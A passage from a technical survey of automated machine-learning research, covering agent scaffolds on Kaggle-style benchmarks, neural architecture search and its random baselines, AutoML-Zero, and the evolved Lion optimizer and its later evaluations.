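Results also depend on how the agent works. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the largest gain came from letting the model run code and inspect files itself, instead of only writing scripts for another program to run. Beyond that, they found little benefit from elaborate scaffolds. In their system, Malena, an agent decides what to try during one long session and gets a short prompt to continue whenever it stops. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four published systems they tested on the same hardware for the same time.

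Other evidence suggests that the scaffold can matter a good deal. In results collected by Zhao and colleagues, Famou-Agent won medals in 43.6% of competitions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and version 2.0 reached 59.6% with the same model. Moving version 2.0 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview added only 4.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that Pro² Agent's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite was 89.4% with its list of problems and 56.1% without it, using the same models and 24 hours in both cases.

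These findings may be compatible. Pro² Agent uses a lightweight model for coding, and Brilliantov and colleagues found that the smallest model in their comparison of published systems, Gemma 4 31B, was the only one for which an outside scaffold did better on average. A strong model may already organize its work in the ways that a scaffold would impose on a weaker one. Brilliantov and colleagues also acknowledge that the systems competing with Malena may have been less well tuned.

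Models and scaffolds do not explain the whole rise. Recent systems generally have faster GPUs than the A10 used in 2024, and some have two. Zhao and colleagues estimate that ScienceFlow would fall to 63.6% with one GPU, which is pessimistic because they count every competition in which it used two GPUs as a loss. Newer models may also have been trained on more discussion of old Kaggle competitions. Chan and colleagues found no sign that such discussion had helped GPT-4o, whose medal rate barely changed when they disguised the competitions, but that test does not cover later models.

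### One long run or several short ones

Brilliantov and colleagues also directly compared one long session with several shorter ones. They gave GLM 5.2 a total of 24 hours on each of the 29 competitions and organized six-hour sessions in four ways. Three built on earlier sessions by continuing from the latest solution, continuing from the best one, or balancing good solutions against neglected ones. The fourth made independent attempts and kept the best. The four methods showed no statistically significant differences in medal rate.

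Malena's single session won medals in 59.4% of competitions, 11.9 percentage points more than the four independent attempts (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 18.6). But the independent attempts had found solutions that were nearly as good. When the researchers used the test answers to pick each method's best submission, Malena beat 71.2% of human entries on average and the independent attempts beat 71.0%. Choosing by validation score instead lowered these averages by 6.8 percentage points for the independent attempts and only 1.9 for Malena.

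The advantage also depended on the model. With GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one long session won significantly more medals than independent attempts, by 10 to 13 points. With the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gain was 3.3 points and could have been due to chance.

### How returns change within a run

For each competition, Zhao and colleagues report how long ScienceFlow took to reach its first medal-winning result, averaged over the runs that won a medal. Sorting the competitions by that time gives the following totals.

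| Hours elapsed | Competitions with a medal | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | |
| 2 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 33 | 11 |
| 8 | 43 | 10 |
| 16 | 50 | 7 |
| 24 | 54 | 4 |

Up to eight hours, each doubling of time added 10 to 12 competitions in which the agent had produced a medal-winning solution, which is close to logarithmic growth. The gain then fell to about seven per doubling. The hourly rate fell much more steeply, from ten competitions in the first hour to one every two hours in the last eight. Each competition is counted from the time a medal-winning solution first existed, whether or not the agent recognized it.

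In tests on MLE-bench Lite, ScienceFlow improved after the first 12 hours only when it had both a mechanism for choosing between the current state and an earlier one and a controller that starts, monitors and stops jobs. The full system's medal rate rose from 77.3% after 12 hours to 80.3% after 24. Without the mechanism for choosing between states, the rate was 66.7% at both times, and without the job controller it was 69.7% at both times.

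Brilliantov and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they measured performance by rank among human competitors. Malena and the three other systems they tracked, all using GLM 5.2, improved quickly in the first few hours and mostly leveled off after five to ten hours. Later gains came as occasional jumps.

However, an agent's results partway through a long run can't substitute for the results of a shorter run. Brilliantov and colleagues gave the same agent different time limits and found that its results at a given hour depended on the limit. The agent seems to adjust its work to the time limit, so it may work differently in a six-hour run than in the first six hours of a 24-hour run. In this test, which used the preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the final result kept improving with longer limits.

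Longer time limits helped independent attempts less. Raising the limit per attempt improved the average attempt, but with total time fixed at about six hours, the best attempt improved little once the limit reached three hours. Agents with a 12-hour limit usually finished well before the time ran out.

A long session also has higher model costs because the agent keeps rereading its history. The model costs about $12 for one Malena run, compared with $2 for AiScientist, which works in shorter threads. Renting the GPU for 24 hours costs more than either, at $24 to $85. If the history outgrows the model's context window, the agent has to continue from a summary. When Brilliantov and colleagues forced this by cutting the limit from a million tokens to 64,000, Malena's medal rate on ten hard competitions fell from 57.5% to 50.0%. With 40 runs at each limit, that difference could be due to chance.

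### How medal counts distort the returns

The medal rate counts each competition as a pass or a fail, so the same improvement in score can raise it a lot or very little. Suppose an agent's scores follow a normal distribution whose average is on the bronze line. The agent has a 50% chance of a medal, and raising its average by half a standard deviation increases that to 69%. If the average were already two standard deviations above the line, the same improvement would raise the chance only from 98% to 99%.

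The medal rate therefore does not count improvements beyond the medal threshold. After about four minutes, ScienceFlow had a medal-winning solution to a competition on the breakdown of mRNA vaccines, and nothing it did there in the rest of the day could raise its medal rate. Counting only gold medals changes the ranking of the systems. Pro² Agent won more medals overall than MARS+ or MLEvolve, but it won gold in 25.3% of competitions in its 48-hour run, compared with 33.8% for MARS+ and 34.7% for MLEvolve.

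The medal rate also doesn't reflect progress well below the medal threshold. In one competition, agents give the chemical names of molecules from their drawings, and the score measures errors in the text, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues report that Pro² Agent first cut its validation error from more than 15 to 4.61. That was probably not enough for a medal, since ScienceFlow averaged 4.85 on the test and won none. A second change cut the validation error to 1.73, and the final solution won bronze with a test score of 1.89. The medal rate therefore probably reflects only the second, smaller improvement.

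This makes it hard to say how much Pro² Agent gained from a second day. It won four more medals in the 48-hour run than in the 24-hour run, but it beat the median human entry in 84.0% of competitions in both. The extra medals could have come from large improvements, or from small improvements to solutions that were already close to bronze.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between breadth and depth. With Gemma 4 31B, Malena's single session had a medal rate 7.9 percentage points higher than that of independent attempts, but its average percentile rank among human entries was 4.0 points lower.

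## Neural architecture search and the effect of the search space

A few of the search spaces used in neural architecture search are small enough for researchers to train every network in them, so they can measure how much of a result comes from the search and how much from the space. An agent working on a Kaggle task is less confined. It can write almost any program, so nobody knows how good the best possible solution is.

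A network's architecture consists of its operations, their order and the connections between them. In the basic form of architecture search, a proposer picks candidate architectures from the search space, each one is trained, and the one with the best validation score is selected.

The proposer can work by random search or by evolution. A third option is reinforcement learning, in which a second network, the controller, writes each architecture as a series of choices. Once the candidate has a score, the controller changes its own weights in the direction

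(R − b) × ∇ log P,

where P is the probability it gave to those choices, R is a reward based on the validation score, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. A better-than-average candidate makes similar choices more likely, and a worse one makes them less likely. The controller starts with small random weights, so its first candidates are close to random ones.

### One candidate through the loop

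*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to produce a family of image classifiers called AmoebaNet. The search used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Every network in the search space was a stack of repeated blocks called cells, and the search could change only the inside of two kinds of cell. Each cell had five steps. A step took two earlier results, applied an operation to each and added the outcomes. The search chose from eight operations, including several convolutions (which detect small patterns) and forms of pooling (which summarize neighboring values).

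A candidate goes through the loop as follows.

1. The program keeps the 100 most recently trained models as its population. It makes 25 random draws from them and takes the most accurate model drawn as the parent.
2. It copies the parent's architecture and makes one random change. For example, it might replace a convolution in the third step of one cell with average pooling.
3. One GPU trains the new network from scratch, passing 25 times over 45,000 images. This takes just under four hours.
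4. The program scores the network on 5,000 other images, adds it to the population and removes the oldest model.

With 450 GPUs, a new model finishes about every 30 seconds, so each one stays in the population for about 50 minutes. The best of the 100 models in the population has a 22% chance of becoming the parent in each round and leaves about 22 offspring. The tenth-best has a chance of about 2%, and a mid-ranked model almost never becomes a parent.

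After each search had produced 20,000 models, Real and colleagues took the best 20 from each, enlarged them and trained them for 600 passes over the data. AmoebaNet-A had the highest validation accuracy of these models.

### What the early searches cost

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern wave of this research. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks for CIFAR-10, using 800 GPUs at once, but did not say how long the search took. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), which Le also co-wrote, gives the length as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. A footnote in that paper mislabels the total as GPU-hours. White and colleagues give the length as two weeks, which would halve the total.

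The 2017 search produced NASNet and introduced the cell-based space that AmoebaNet later used. It took less GPU time partly because it searched for one small cell instead of a whole network and partly because it ran on newer GPUs.

| Search | Candidates | GPUs and time | GPU-days | GPU-hours per candidate | CIFAR-10 test error (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 for 28 days | 22,400 | 42 | 3.65% (37.4 million) |
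| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 for 4 days | 2,000 | 2.4 | 3.41% (3.3 million) |
| AmoebaNet, one run | 20,000 | 450 for about 7 days | 3,150 | 3.8 | 3.34% (3.2 million) |

These searches trained far more candidates in parallel than in sequence. Each of Zoph and Le's GPUs trained about 16 candidates one after another, so a typical sequence of candidates, each building on earlier results, could be only about 16 long. For NASNet and AmoebaNet, the figure was about 44.

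The gains over human designs were modest. Zoph and Le's network had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, between the 3.74% and 3.46% of two versions of DenseNet, a network designed by people. The search itself reached 4.47%, and widening every layer by hand reduced that to 3.65%. A larger NASNet with extra data augmentation cut the CIFAR-10 record from 2.56% to 2.40%. On ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs, NASNet classified 82.7% correctly, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design. AmoebaNet-A, which came from a different search method and used a different cell, reached 82.8% at a similar size, a gain of 0.1 points over NASNet. Real and colleagues then made it more than five times larger, which added 1.1 points and brought it to 83.9%.

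Real and colleagues also ran the first controlled comparison of evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, with five searches for each. All 15 used the same search space, training code and number of candidates. If each run took as long as the table suggests, the comparison used about 47,000 GPU-days. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning ended with similar accuracy, and both seemed to be approaching the same limit. Random search ended with lower accuracy than either. In smaller tests, evolution's advantage was clearest in the largest search space.

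The earlier comparison by Zoph and colleagues also favored a proposer that learns. After 20 passes over the data, the best network found by reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best found by random search. But they noted that the gap was smaller than in the 2016 work, and took this as a sign that their new search space was well constructed.

A person can improve on a search's output by studying its results, as the later AmoebaNet-D shows. Real and colleagues looked at which changes were still producing improvements late in a search, then applied more of them by hand. The resulting network won a competition for the lowest cost of training to a set ImageNet accuracy, at $49.30. That was 16% better than the runner-up, although lower numerical precision and a new learning-rate schedule also contributed.

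### The test by random baselines

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes two random baselines. Random sampling draws one network and returns it, so it spends no compute on search and its expected result is the average of the space. A method that only matches this baseline gains nothing from searching. Random search samples many networks and keeps the best, so a method that only matches it gains nothing from the way it proposes candidates.

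Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fair budget. Earlier papers had let it try between one and 24 networks. They used the asynchronous successive halving described in the first section, which stops weak candidates early, to evaluate more than 700 networks in nine GPU-days. The best network had an average error of 3.03% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.29% for an earlier random baseline. DARTS, a leading method that adjusts the architecture gradually during training, reached 2.78% in their rerun. The larger budget therefore closed about half the gap between the earlier random baseline and DARTS.

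A second test used the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text for language modeling, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Random search with early stopping scored 56.4 and DARTS scored 55.9. Random search with a less compute-intensive way of scoring candidates scored 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, so repeating a search could change the result more than switching methods. A recurrent network designed by hand scored 54.4.

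In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran three well-known methods ten times each and compared the results with a tougher baseline of ten randomly sampled networks.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 | 96.79% |
| DARTS | 60.61 | 96.62% |
| NAO | 61.99 | 96.86% |
| One random network | 60.13 | 96.44% |

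None of the three search methods was significantly better than a random network on text, and NAO was significantly worse. ENAS and NAO were significantly better on images, but by less than half a percentage point.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the test to eight methods and five image datasets. They compared each method with random networks from its own search space, trained the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than the average random network. Only PDARTS did better on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the dataset on which researchers had tuned most of these methods, the largest gain was 0.69 percentage points.

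### Why a good space makes searches look alike

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, the most widely used search space at the time. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. Choosing the best of the 214 therefore gained 0.53 points, on average, over picking one at random.

The returns to any search scale with the standard deviation of accuracy across the search space. Suppose one method finds a network that only one in 100 random networks would beat, and another finds one that only one in 10,000 would beat. If accuracy follows a normal curve, the two networks' accuracies are 1.39 standard deviations apart. That gap is 0.32 points in the DARTS space, but it would be 2.8 points in a space with a standard deviation of two points.

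A difference of 0.32 points is hard to detect because training is noisy. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 networks with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights among other things, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. The networks' ranking also changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between the two sets of results, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

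The networks are alike because people make most of the important decisions before the search begins, fixing the overall structure, the number of cells and the list of operations. Zoph and colleagues, for example, chose operations for NASNet that were already common in the literature. When Yang and colleagues replaced the operations in the DARTS space with a less efficient set, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the overall structure matters more than the details left to the search.

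The training recipe matters even more. Yang and colleagues trained the same eight random networks with different recipes and found that accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the simplest recipe and the most elaborate. The best of the eight networks reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time. Researchers who introduce a new search method along with a new recipe can easily credit the search with gains that came from the recipe.

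Random search has also matched evolution in a search space designed by agents. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes an agent system that supplies a starting architecture with slots for a search to fill. Evolution and random search each gave the best result on three of six tasks, which the paper attributes to the many strong candidates in the space. Researchers have reported similar results for code evolution. RegNet's main method was to have people narrow the search space.

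### Where random search falls short

Search methods are hard to tell apart in a space full of good networks, even if some methods are better than others. NAS-Bench-101 offers a more sensitive test. It reports the results of training all 423,624 networks in a small space three times each on CIFAR-10, so anyone can simulate a search by looking up scores.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, ran such simulations 600 times.

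| Method | Networks trained | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66% |
| Evolution | 2,000 | 93.97% |
| Evolution | 5,000 | 94.04% |
| Choosing by validation score from the whole space | 423,624 | 94.18% |
| Network with the highest test accuracy | | 94.32% |

The realistic target is 94.18%, because a search can't use test accuracy to choose its winner. Random search fell 0.52 points short of that, even though its winner would on average have ranked about 212th in the whole space by validation score, in the top 0.05%. This space also includes many networks that train badly, some made up only of pooling, so a method that learns to avoid them has an advantage that it would lack in the DARTS space.

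Evolution closed 60% of the gap with the same number of networks. After that, going from 2,000 to 5,000 networks added only 0.07 points, or about 0.05 per doubling.

Wen and colleagues did much better with a method that needs only two rounds of training. They trained 172 random networks, used the results to train a model that predicts accuracy from architecture, and scored the rest of the search space with little compute. They then trained the networks with the best predictions. The method needed roughly 220 networks to match the test accuracy that evolution reached with 5,000, about 23 times fewer. Each round can run entirely in parallel, so the advantage came from using the earlier results well, with very few sequential steps.

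Prediction is easier here than it would be in most research. Every candidate is built from the same small set of parts, so 172 examples provide a lot of information about the others. Wen and colleagues also tried the method in a space of about 7 × 10¹⁷ image networks, where it clearly beat random search but only matched ProxylessNAS, an existing search method.

### How cheaper evaluation changed the cost

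The early searches trained every candidate from scratch. Later ones used much less compute per candidate, mainly through early stopping, as in the successive halving above, or weight sharing. In weight sharing, the program trains one large network that contains every candidate. At each training step, it activates one candidate's operations and updates only their weights. Other candidates reuse those weights, so the program can score thousands of architectures without training each one.

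Li and Talwalkar estimated the cost per candidate.

| Way of scoring a candidate | CIFAR-10 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4 GPU-hours | 12 GPU-hours |
| Early stopping | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Weight sharing | 0.8 minutes | 0.2 minutes |

On CIFAR-10, early stopping used about 13 times less compute than full training, and weight sharing about 300 times less. DARTS took five GPU-days in total and reached an error of 2.76%. NASNet had taken 2,000 GPU-days to reach 2.65% with a network of similar size, and another AmoebaNet had taken 3,150 to reach 2.55%. The search spaces and training recipes differed, so the comparison is rough, but using 400 to 600 times as much compute reduced the error by at most 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

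Most of the original compute therefore went to measuring small differences precisely. A search of five GPU-days still might not have been enough in 2016, because the low-compute methods started from a space much like NASNet's, with a good frame and a good list of operations. The compute reported for these methods can also leave out failed trials. The published search time for ENAS, which introduced weight sharing, was half a GPU-day, but a later reproduction took six GPU-days.

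Weight sharing also makes the scores much less reliable. Yu and colleagues trained all 32 networks in a tiny search space for text and compared their true ranking with their ranking under shared weights. The rank correlation was essentially zero (−0.004), and in a space of image networks it was 0.195. When they trained the proposers without weight sharing, the results on images beat random sampling by a significant margin. These methods therefore did poorly both because the search space left little to gain from searching and because weight sharing ranked the networks unreliably.

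Random baselines need to account for the lower compute used by efficient search methods. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) calculates that one run of its search takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random networks in full. The search should therefore be compared with about that many random networks, since one would be too easy to beat and thousands would be too hard to match.

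In their survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) conclude that methods that optimize the architecture and the weights together are generally more accurate and efficient than those that sample candidates. The efficiency gain is plausible. Accuracy rankings are weaker evidence when they rest on results from different papers, because a better training recipe can improve accuracy several times as much as a better search.

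### From image classifiers to language models

In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), Google researchers So, Liang and Le applied the same approach to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They ran an evolutionary search on English-to-German translation, included the existing Transformer in the starting population, and gave more training to candidates that passed a series of performance thresholds. Searches that began from random networks did worse, so the result depended heavily on the human design. The evolved version matched the quality of a large Transformer while using 37.6% fewer parameters. At a small size, it scored 0.7 points higher than the Transformer on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality.

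That architecture's mixture of convolutions and branching paths did not become standard in language models. Two of its components, gated linear units and the Swish activation function, became common, but both existed before the search. In 2021, Narang, Chung and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the Transformer, including this architecture, in one codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

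The search that produced Primer (So et al., 2021) had more lasting success. It looked for Transformers that take less compute to train, in a wider space where candidates were written as programs built from basic operations. Two simple changes accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of the ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The other adds a small convolution after the three projections that feed the attention mechanism. In a test with 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third of the training compute to match an ordinary Transformer.

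Squared ReLU has stayed in use, in NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models and in Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source language model project. Similar short convolutions are common in models with linear attention, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, although these convolutions have other origins as well. In both cases, people could take one simple change out of a complicated winning design and test it elsewhere. The search did not do this interpretation, which is part of guided iteration.

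### When discoveries grow but the best result barely moves

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu, Nan and colleagues describe ASI-Arch, a system of language-model agents that propose new linear-attention architectures, write the code, train the models and analyze the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours (833 GPU-days) and found 106 architectures that the team counted as state of the art. The number of these architectures grew roughly linearly with computing time, which the team presented as the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery.

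Random search would also produce a straight line. If each experiment has the same chance p of beating a fixed baseline, the expected number of successes after N experiments is p × N, whether or not the system learns anything. ASI-Arch's totals correspond to a success rate of 6%. The table shows what that rate would imply if the scores were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

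| Experiments | Architectures above the baseline | Expected lead of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.95σ |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1.69σ |
| 10,000 | 600 | 2.30σ |

Going from 1,000 experiments to 10,000 adds 540 discoveries but improves the best result by only 0.61σ. With the spread that Yang and colleagues measured in the DARTS space, this improvement would be 0.14 percentage points, about the same as the average effect of changing the random seed.

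The total depends on what counts as a discovery. Suppose an architecture counted only if it beat every earlier candidate as well as the original baseline. Among N independent attempts from a fixed distribution, the expected number of architectures that set a new record is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or about ln N + 0.58. For 1,773 attempts, that is about eight, and ten times as many attempts would add two or three more.

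A search that learns to propose better architectures should beat a fixed baseline more often over time, so its running total of successes should curve upwards. A straight line is therefore weak evidence of learning. Many successes are still useful if they work for different reasons and people can combine them, but counting them does not show whether either is true.

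## AutoML-Zero: searching from basic mathematical operations

Random search does well in carefully designed spaces because people have already filled them with good networks. Real had led the AmoebaNet work, which gave its search ready-made parts such as convolutions. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) instead searches for whole learning algorithms built from operations such as addition, cosine and matrix multiplication, to reduce the bias toward designs that people already know.

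### How a program learns, and how one mutation changes it

Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup runs once and fills in starting values. Predict receives the features of one example and writes a prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. The memory consists of numbered slots for single numbers (s0, s1 and so on), vectors (v0, v1) and matrices (m0, m1). The evaluator runs Predict and Learn on one training example after another, then scores Predict alone on new examples.

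Here is a made-up example of a program that almost learns. The features are in v0, the correct answer is in s0, and the evaluator reads the prediction from s1.

| Function | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | s2 = 0.1 | sets the size of each adjustment |
| Predict | s1 = dot(v0, v1) | multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results |
| Learn | s3 = s0 − s1 | computes the error |
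| Learn | s3 = s2 × s3 | scales the error down |
| Learn | v2 = s3 × v0 | computes a correction for each weight |

All memory starts at zero and no instruction changes the weights in v1, so this program always predicts 0. Suppose a mutation adds the line v1 = v1 + v2 to the end of Learn. The child applies its corrections, moving each weight in the direction that reduces the error, which is a form of gradient descent. On an example with features 1 and 2 and a correct answer of 1, its first three predictions are 0, 0.5 and 0.75.

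Other mutations delete an instruction, change one input, output or constant of an instruction, or replace a whole function with random instructions. Selection works as it did for AmoebaNet, but the initial programs are all empty.

The parent's three Learn instructions were useless until the fourth was added, so they could not have helped the parent get selected. Programs in the search may carry useless instructions like these, and a later mutation can make them useful.

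### A trillion programs

In the main experiments, each task was to tell two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes apart. To make the tasks quick, Real and colleagues compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Each search ran on 10,000 ordinary processor cores for five days, or 50,000 core-days. In a competition entry about the work, they said a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs.

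That averages about four milliseconds of core time per program, compared with almost four GPU-hours per AmoebaNet candidate. Each core tried about 100 million programs one after another, enough to replace its population of 100 a million times, while each GPU in the AmoebaNet search trained about 44 networks.

Real and Liang (2020), in a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, report that the search first found linear models with fixed weights. It then found gradient descent, in a flawed form that later mutations soon corrected, followed by a series of refinements. The best program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs together, scaled its gradients to a standard length, and made predictions with the sum of its weights from every training step. Researchers had already invented each of these techniques or a similar one. Removing the summed weights lowered validation accuracy by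 4.1 percentage points, the largest drop of the four, while removing the noise lowered it by only 0.2.

The search's best-known result, a two-layer neural network, came from a separate and easier experiment. Real and colleagues generated the correct answers with a network of that kind, allowed only the operations such a network needs, and fixed the length of each function. The evolved program stored the right weights in its code when there was only one task, but it had to learn them when there were many tasks that needed different weights. In that case the search produced working code for backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network with several layers.

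In the main experiments, 13 of 20 searches produced a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best program reached 84.1% on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model, after comparable tuning. It also beat both on three other image datasets. Both were weak baselines, though. AmoebaNet had already reached 96.7% on the harder task of distinguishing all ten classes, although with more training images. Real and Liang acknowledged that they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm.

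### When good candidates are one in a trillion

Real and colleagues measured how rare good programs are by generating random ones and counting how many beat a hand-designed solution. They used very simple tasks, in which the answer is a weighted sum of eight features (linear) or that sum plus a constant (affine). Even then, they had to restrict the operations and fix the program lengths for random search to find anything. The table compares its success rate per program with that of evolution.

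| What the search had to write | Good programs | Evolution's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Learn function only | 1 in 10⁶ | 2.9 times |
| Linear model, whole program | 1 in 10⁷ | 5.6 times |
| Affine model, Learn function only | 1 in 10⁹ | 150 times |
| Affine model, whole program | 1 in 10¹² | 23,000 times |

Adding one constant to the formula made good programs 100,000 times rarer. Random search then needed a trillion programs per success on average, while evolution needed about 43 million. When a neural network generated the target answers, random search found no solution.

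Evolution's advantage comes from keeping partial progress. Suppose a program needs six particular instructions and a random instruction has a one in 100 chance of being right. Getting all six right at once takes about 100⁶, or a trillion, attempts. A search that could keep each correct instruction as it was found would need about 600. The measured advantage is far smaller because many instructions improve the score only in combination, as in the invented program above. If no partial solution scored better than an empty program, evolution would lose most of its advantage.

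More processors helped little without a better search method. In a smaller version of the experiment, Real and colleagues compared basic evolution with a version that had four improvements: processes exchanged programs, skipped duplicates, stopped weak programs early, and worked on handwritten digits as well as CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average accuracy on new tasks of the best program from each search.

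| Processes | Basic evolution | With all four improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 73.8% |

In basic evolution the processes worked independently, so adding more only broadened the search. Using 100 times as many processes raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points for the improved method. Basic evolution never beat the 75.0% accuracy of a plain neural network, while the improved method did so in 10% of searches with 100 processes and 53% with 1,000.

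### What people still supplied

The "zero" in the name describes the starting programs, which were empty. People still made many of the decisions.

- They chose the 65 operations, using the rule that a student should have met them by the end of high school. The list leaves out derivatives but includes matrix multiplication and a step function, both useful for training neural networks.
- They fixed the three functions and had the program process one example at a time, without loops. This rules out techniques that work on batches of examples, and the search has to discover each layer of a network separately.
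- They limited programs to 21 instructions in Setup, 21 in Predict and 45 in Learn, with a small memory and a maximum running time.
- They wrote the check for duplicates. It runs each program briefly on a fixed set of examples and reuses an earlier score if all 20 predictions match those of a previous program. This made the search about four times faster.
- They chose the tasks, which influenced what evolved. In searches that started from a working neural network, all 30 runs with short training produced a learning rate that falls over time, compared with three of 30 runs with longer training.

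Researchers also had to interpret the results. Some programs used the length of a vector as their learning rate because it happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. On larger images the value was wrong and accuracy collapsed, so they had to find the instruction and replace it with a constant they could tune.

### From AutoML-Zero to Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to a single part of the learning algorithm, the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient.

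The search now started with the model and its gradients provided, and with AdamW instead of an empty program. It could combine 45 mathematical functions in any order. Good programs were still rare. The best of more than two million random programs was significantly worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even when the tuning used four times as much compute.

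Each search used 100 of Google's TPU V2 chips for about 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Skipping duplicates left 20,000 to 30,000 that needed training. Including repeated searches, the total compute was about 3,000 TPU-days. Chen and colleagues then tested promising programs on increasingly large tasks, because many that did well on small tasks did not do well elsewhere.

The winning program had 21 statements. Software removed those that had no effect on the result, and people did the rest. They deleted two functions that made no difference to quality. They noticed that three statements (square a number, take the root, divide the original number by it) together return only its sign. They also merged two averaging steps with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1 into one with a constant of 0.99, the product of the two. The result was Lion, which has six statements and amounts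 to

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients, η the learning rate, and λ the strength of a pull toward zero. The sign is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount regardless of its gradient's size, apart from the pull toward zero. Lion saves memory by keeping one running average per weight instead of two.

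Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one image model by 2.0 percentage points, or by 0.7 when training used heavily altered images. Lion matched AdamW with up to five times less compute for image models trained on a very large dataset, and with up to 2.3 times less for an image generator. The gains were smaller when the data were plentiful and of high quality. Language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW, although their average scores on other language tasks were slightly higher.

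### How Lion fared in later tests

Later comparisons have been less favorable to Lion. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 language models to compare 11 optimizers. Lion did poorly with small batches of 16,000 tokens, probably because taking the sign makes the update sensitive to noise in the gradient. With batches of 131,000 tokens, it beat AdamW in short training runs, and with 262,000 it was close behind the top two optimizers. This supports Chen and colleagues' finding that Lion's advantage grows with batch size. On the largest ordinary models in the study, which had 720 million parameters, two human-designed optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, led by a clear margin.

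Lion also needs its own settings. *PowerStep* (2026), which proposes a rival optimizer, found that Lion nearly matched AdamW on two language models at the low learning rate Lion's inventors recommend, but became unstable at the rate that suited AdamW. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) calls Lion a clear negative result. Training broke down in two of three runs on one text task, but these tests used models with at most 137 million parameters.

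Tuning can explain part of the gap between early claims and later tests. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that a poorly tuned AdamW makes any new method look better than it is. Even a single setting can matter a good deal. In one tuning sweep from *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), raising a momentum constant from 0.90 to 0.95 increased the loss from 3.48 to 3.70.

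Lion is therefore a usable alternative to AdamW, particularly with large batches and limited memory, but has not replaced it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first serious challenger to AdamW is Muon, an optimizer designed by people and used to train GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. In the small-scale tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when the two were compared by training time.

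### What a larger space costs

Real and Liang compare choosing a search space to building a house. Bricks allow more designs than prefabricated rooms, but also many more bad ones. Both effects appear in the history of optimizer search.

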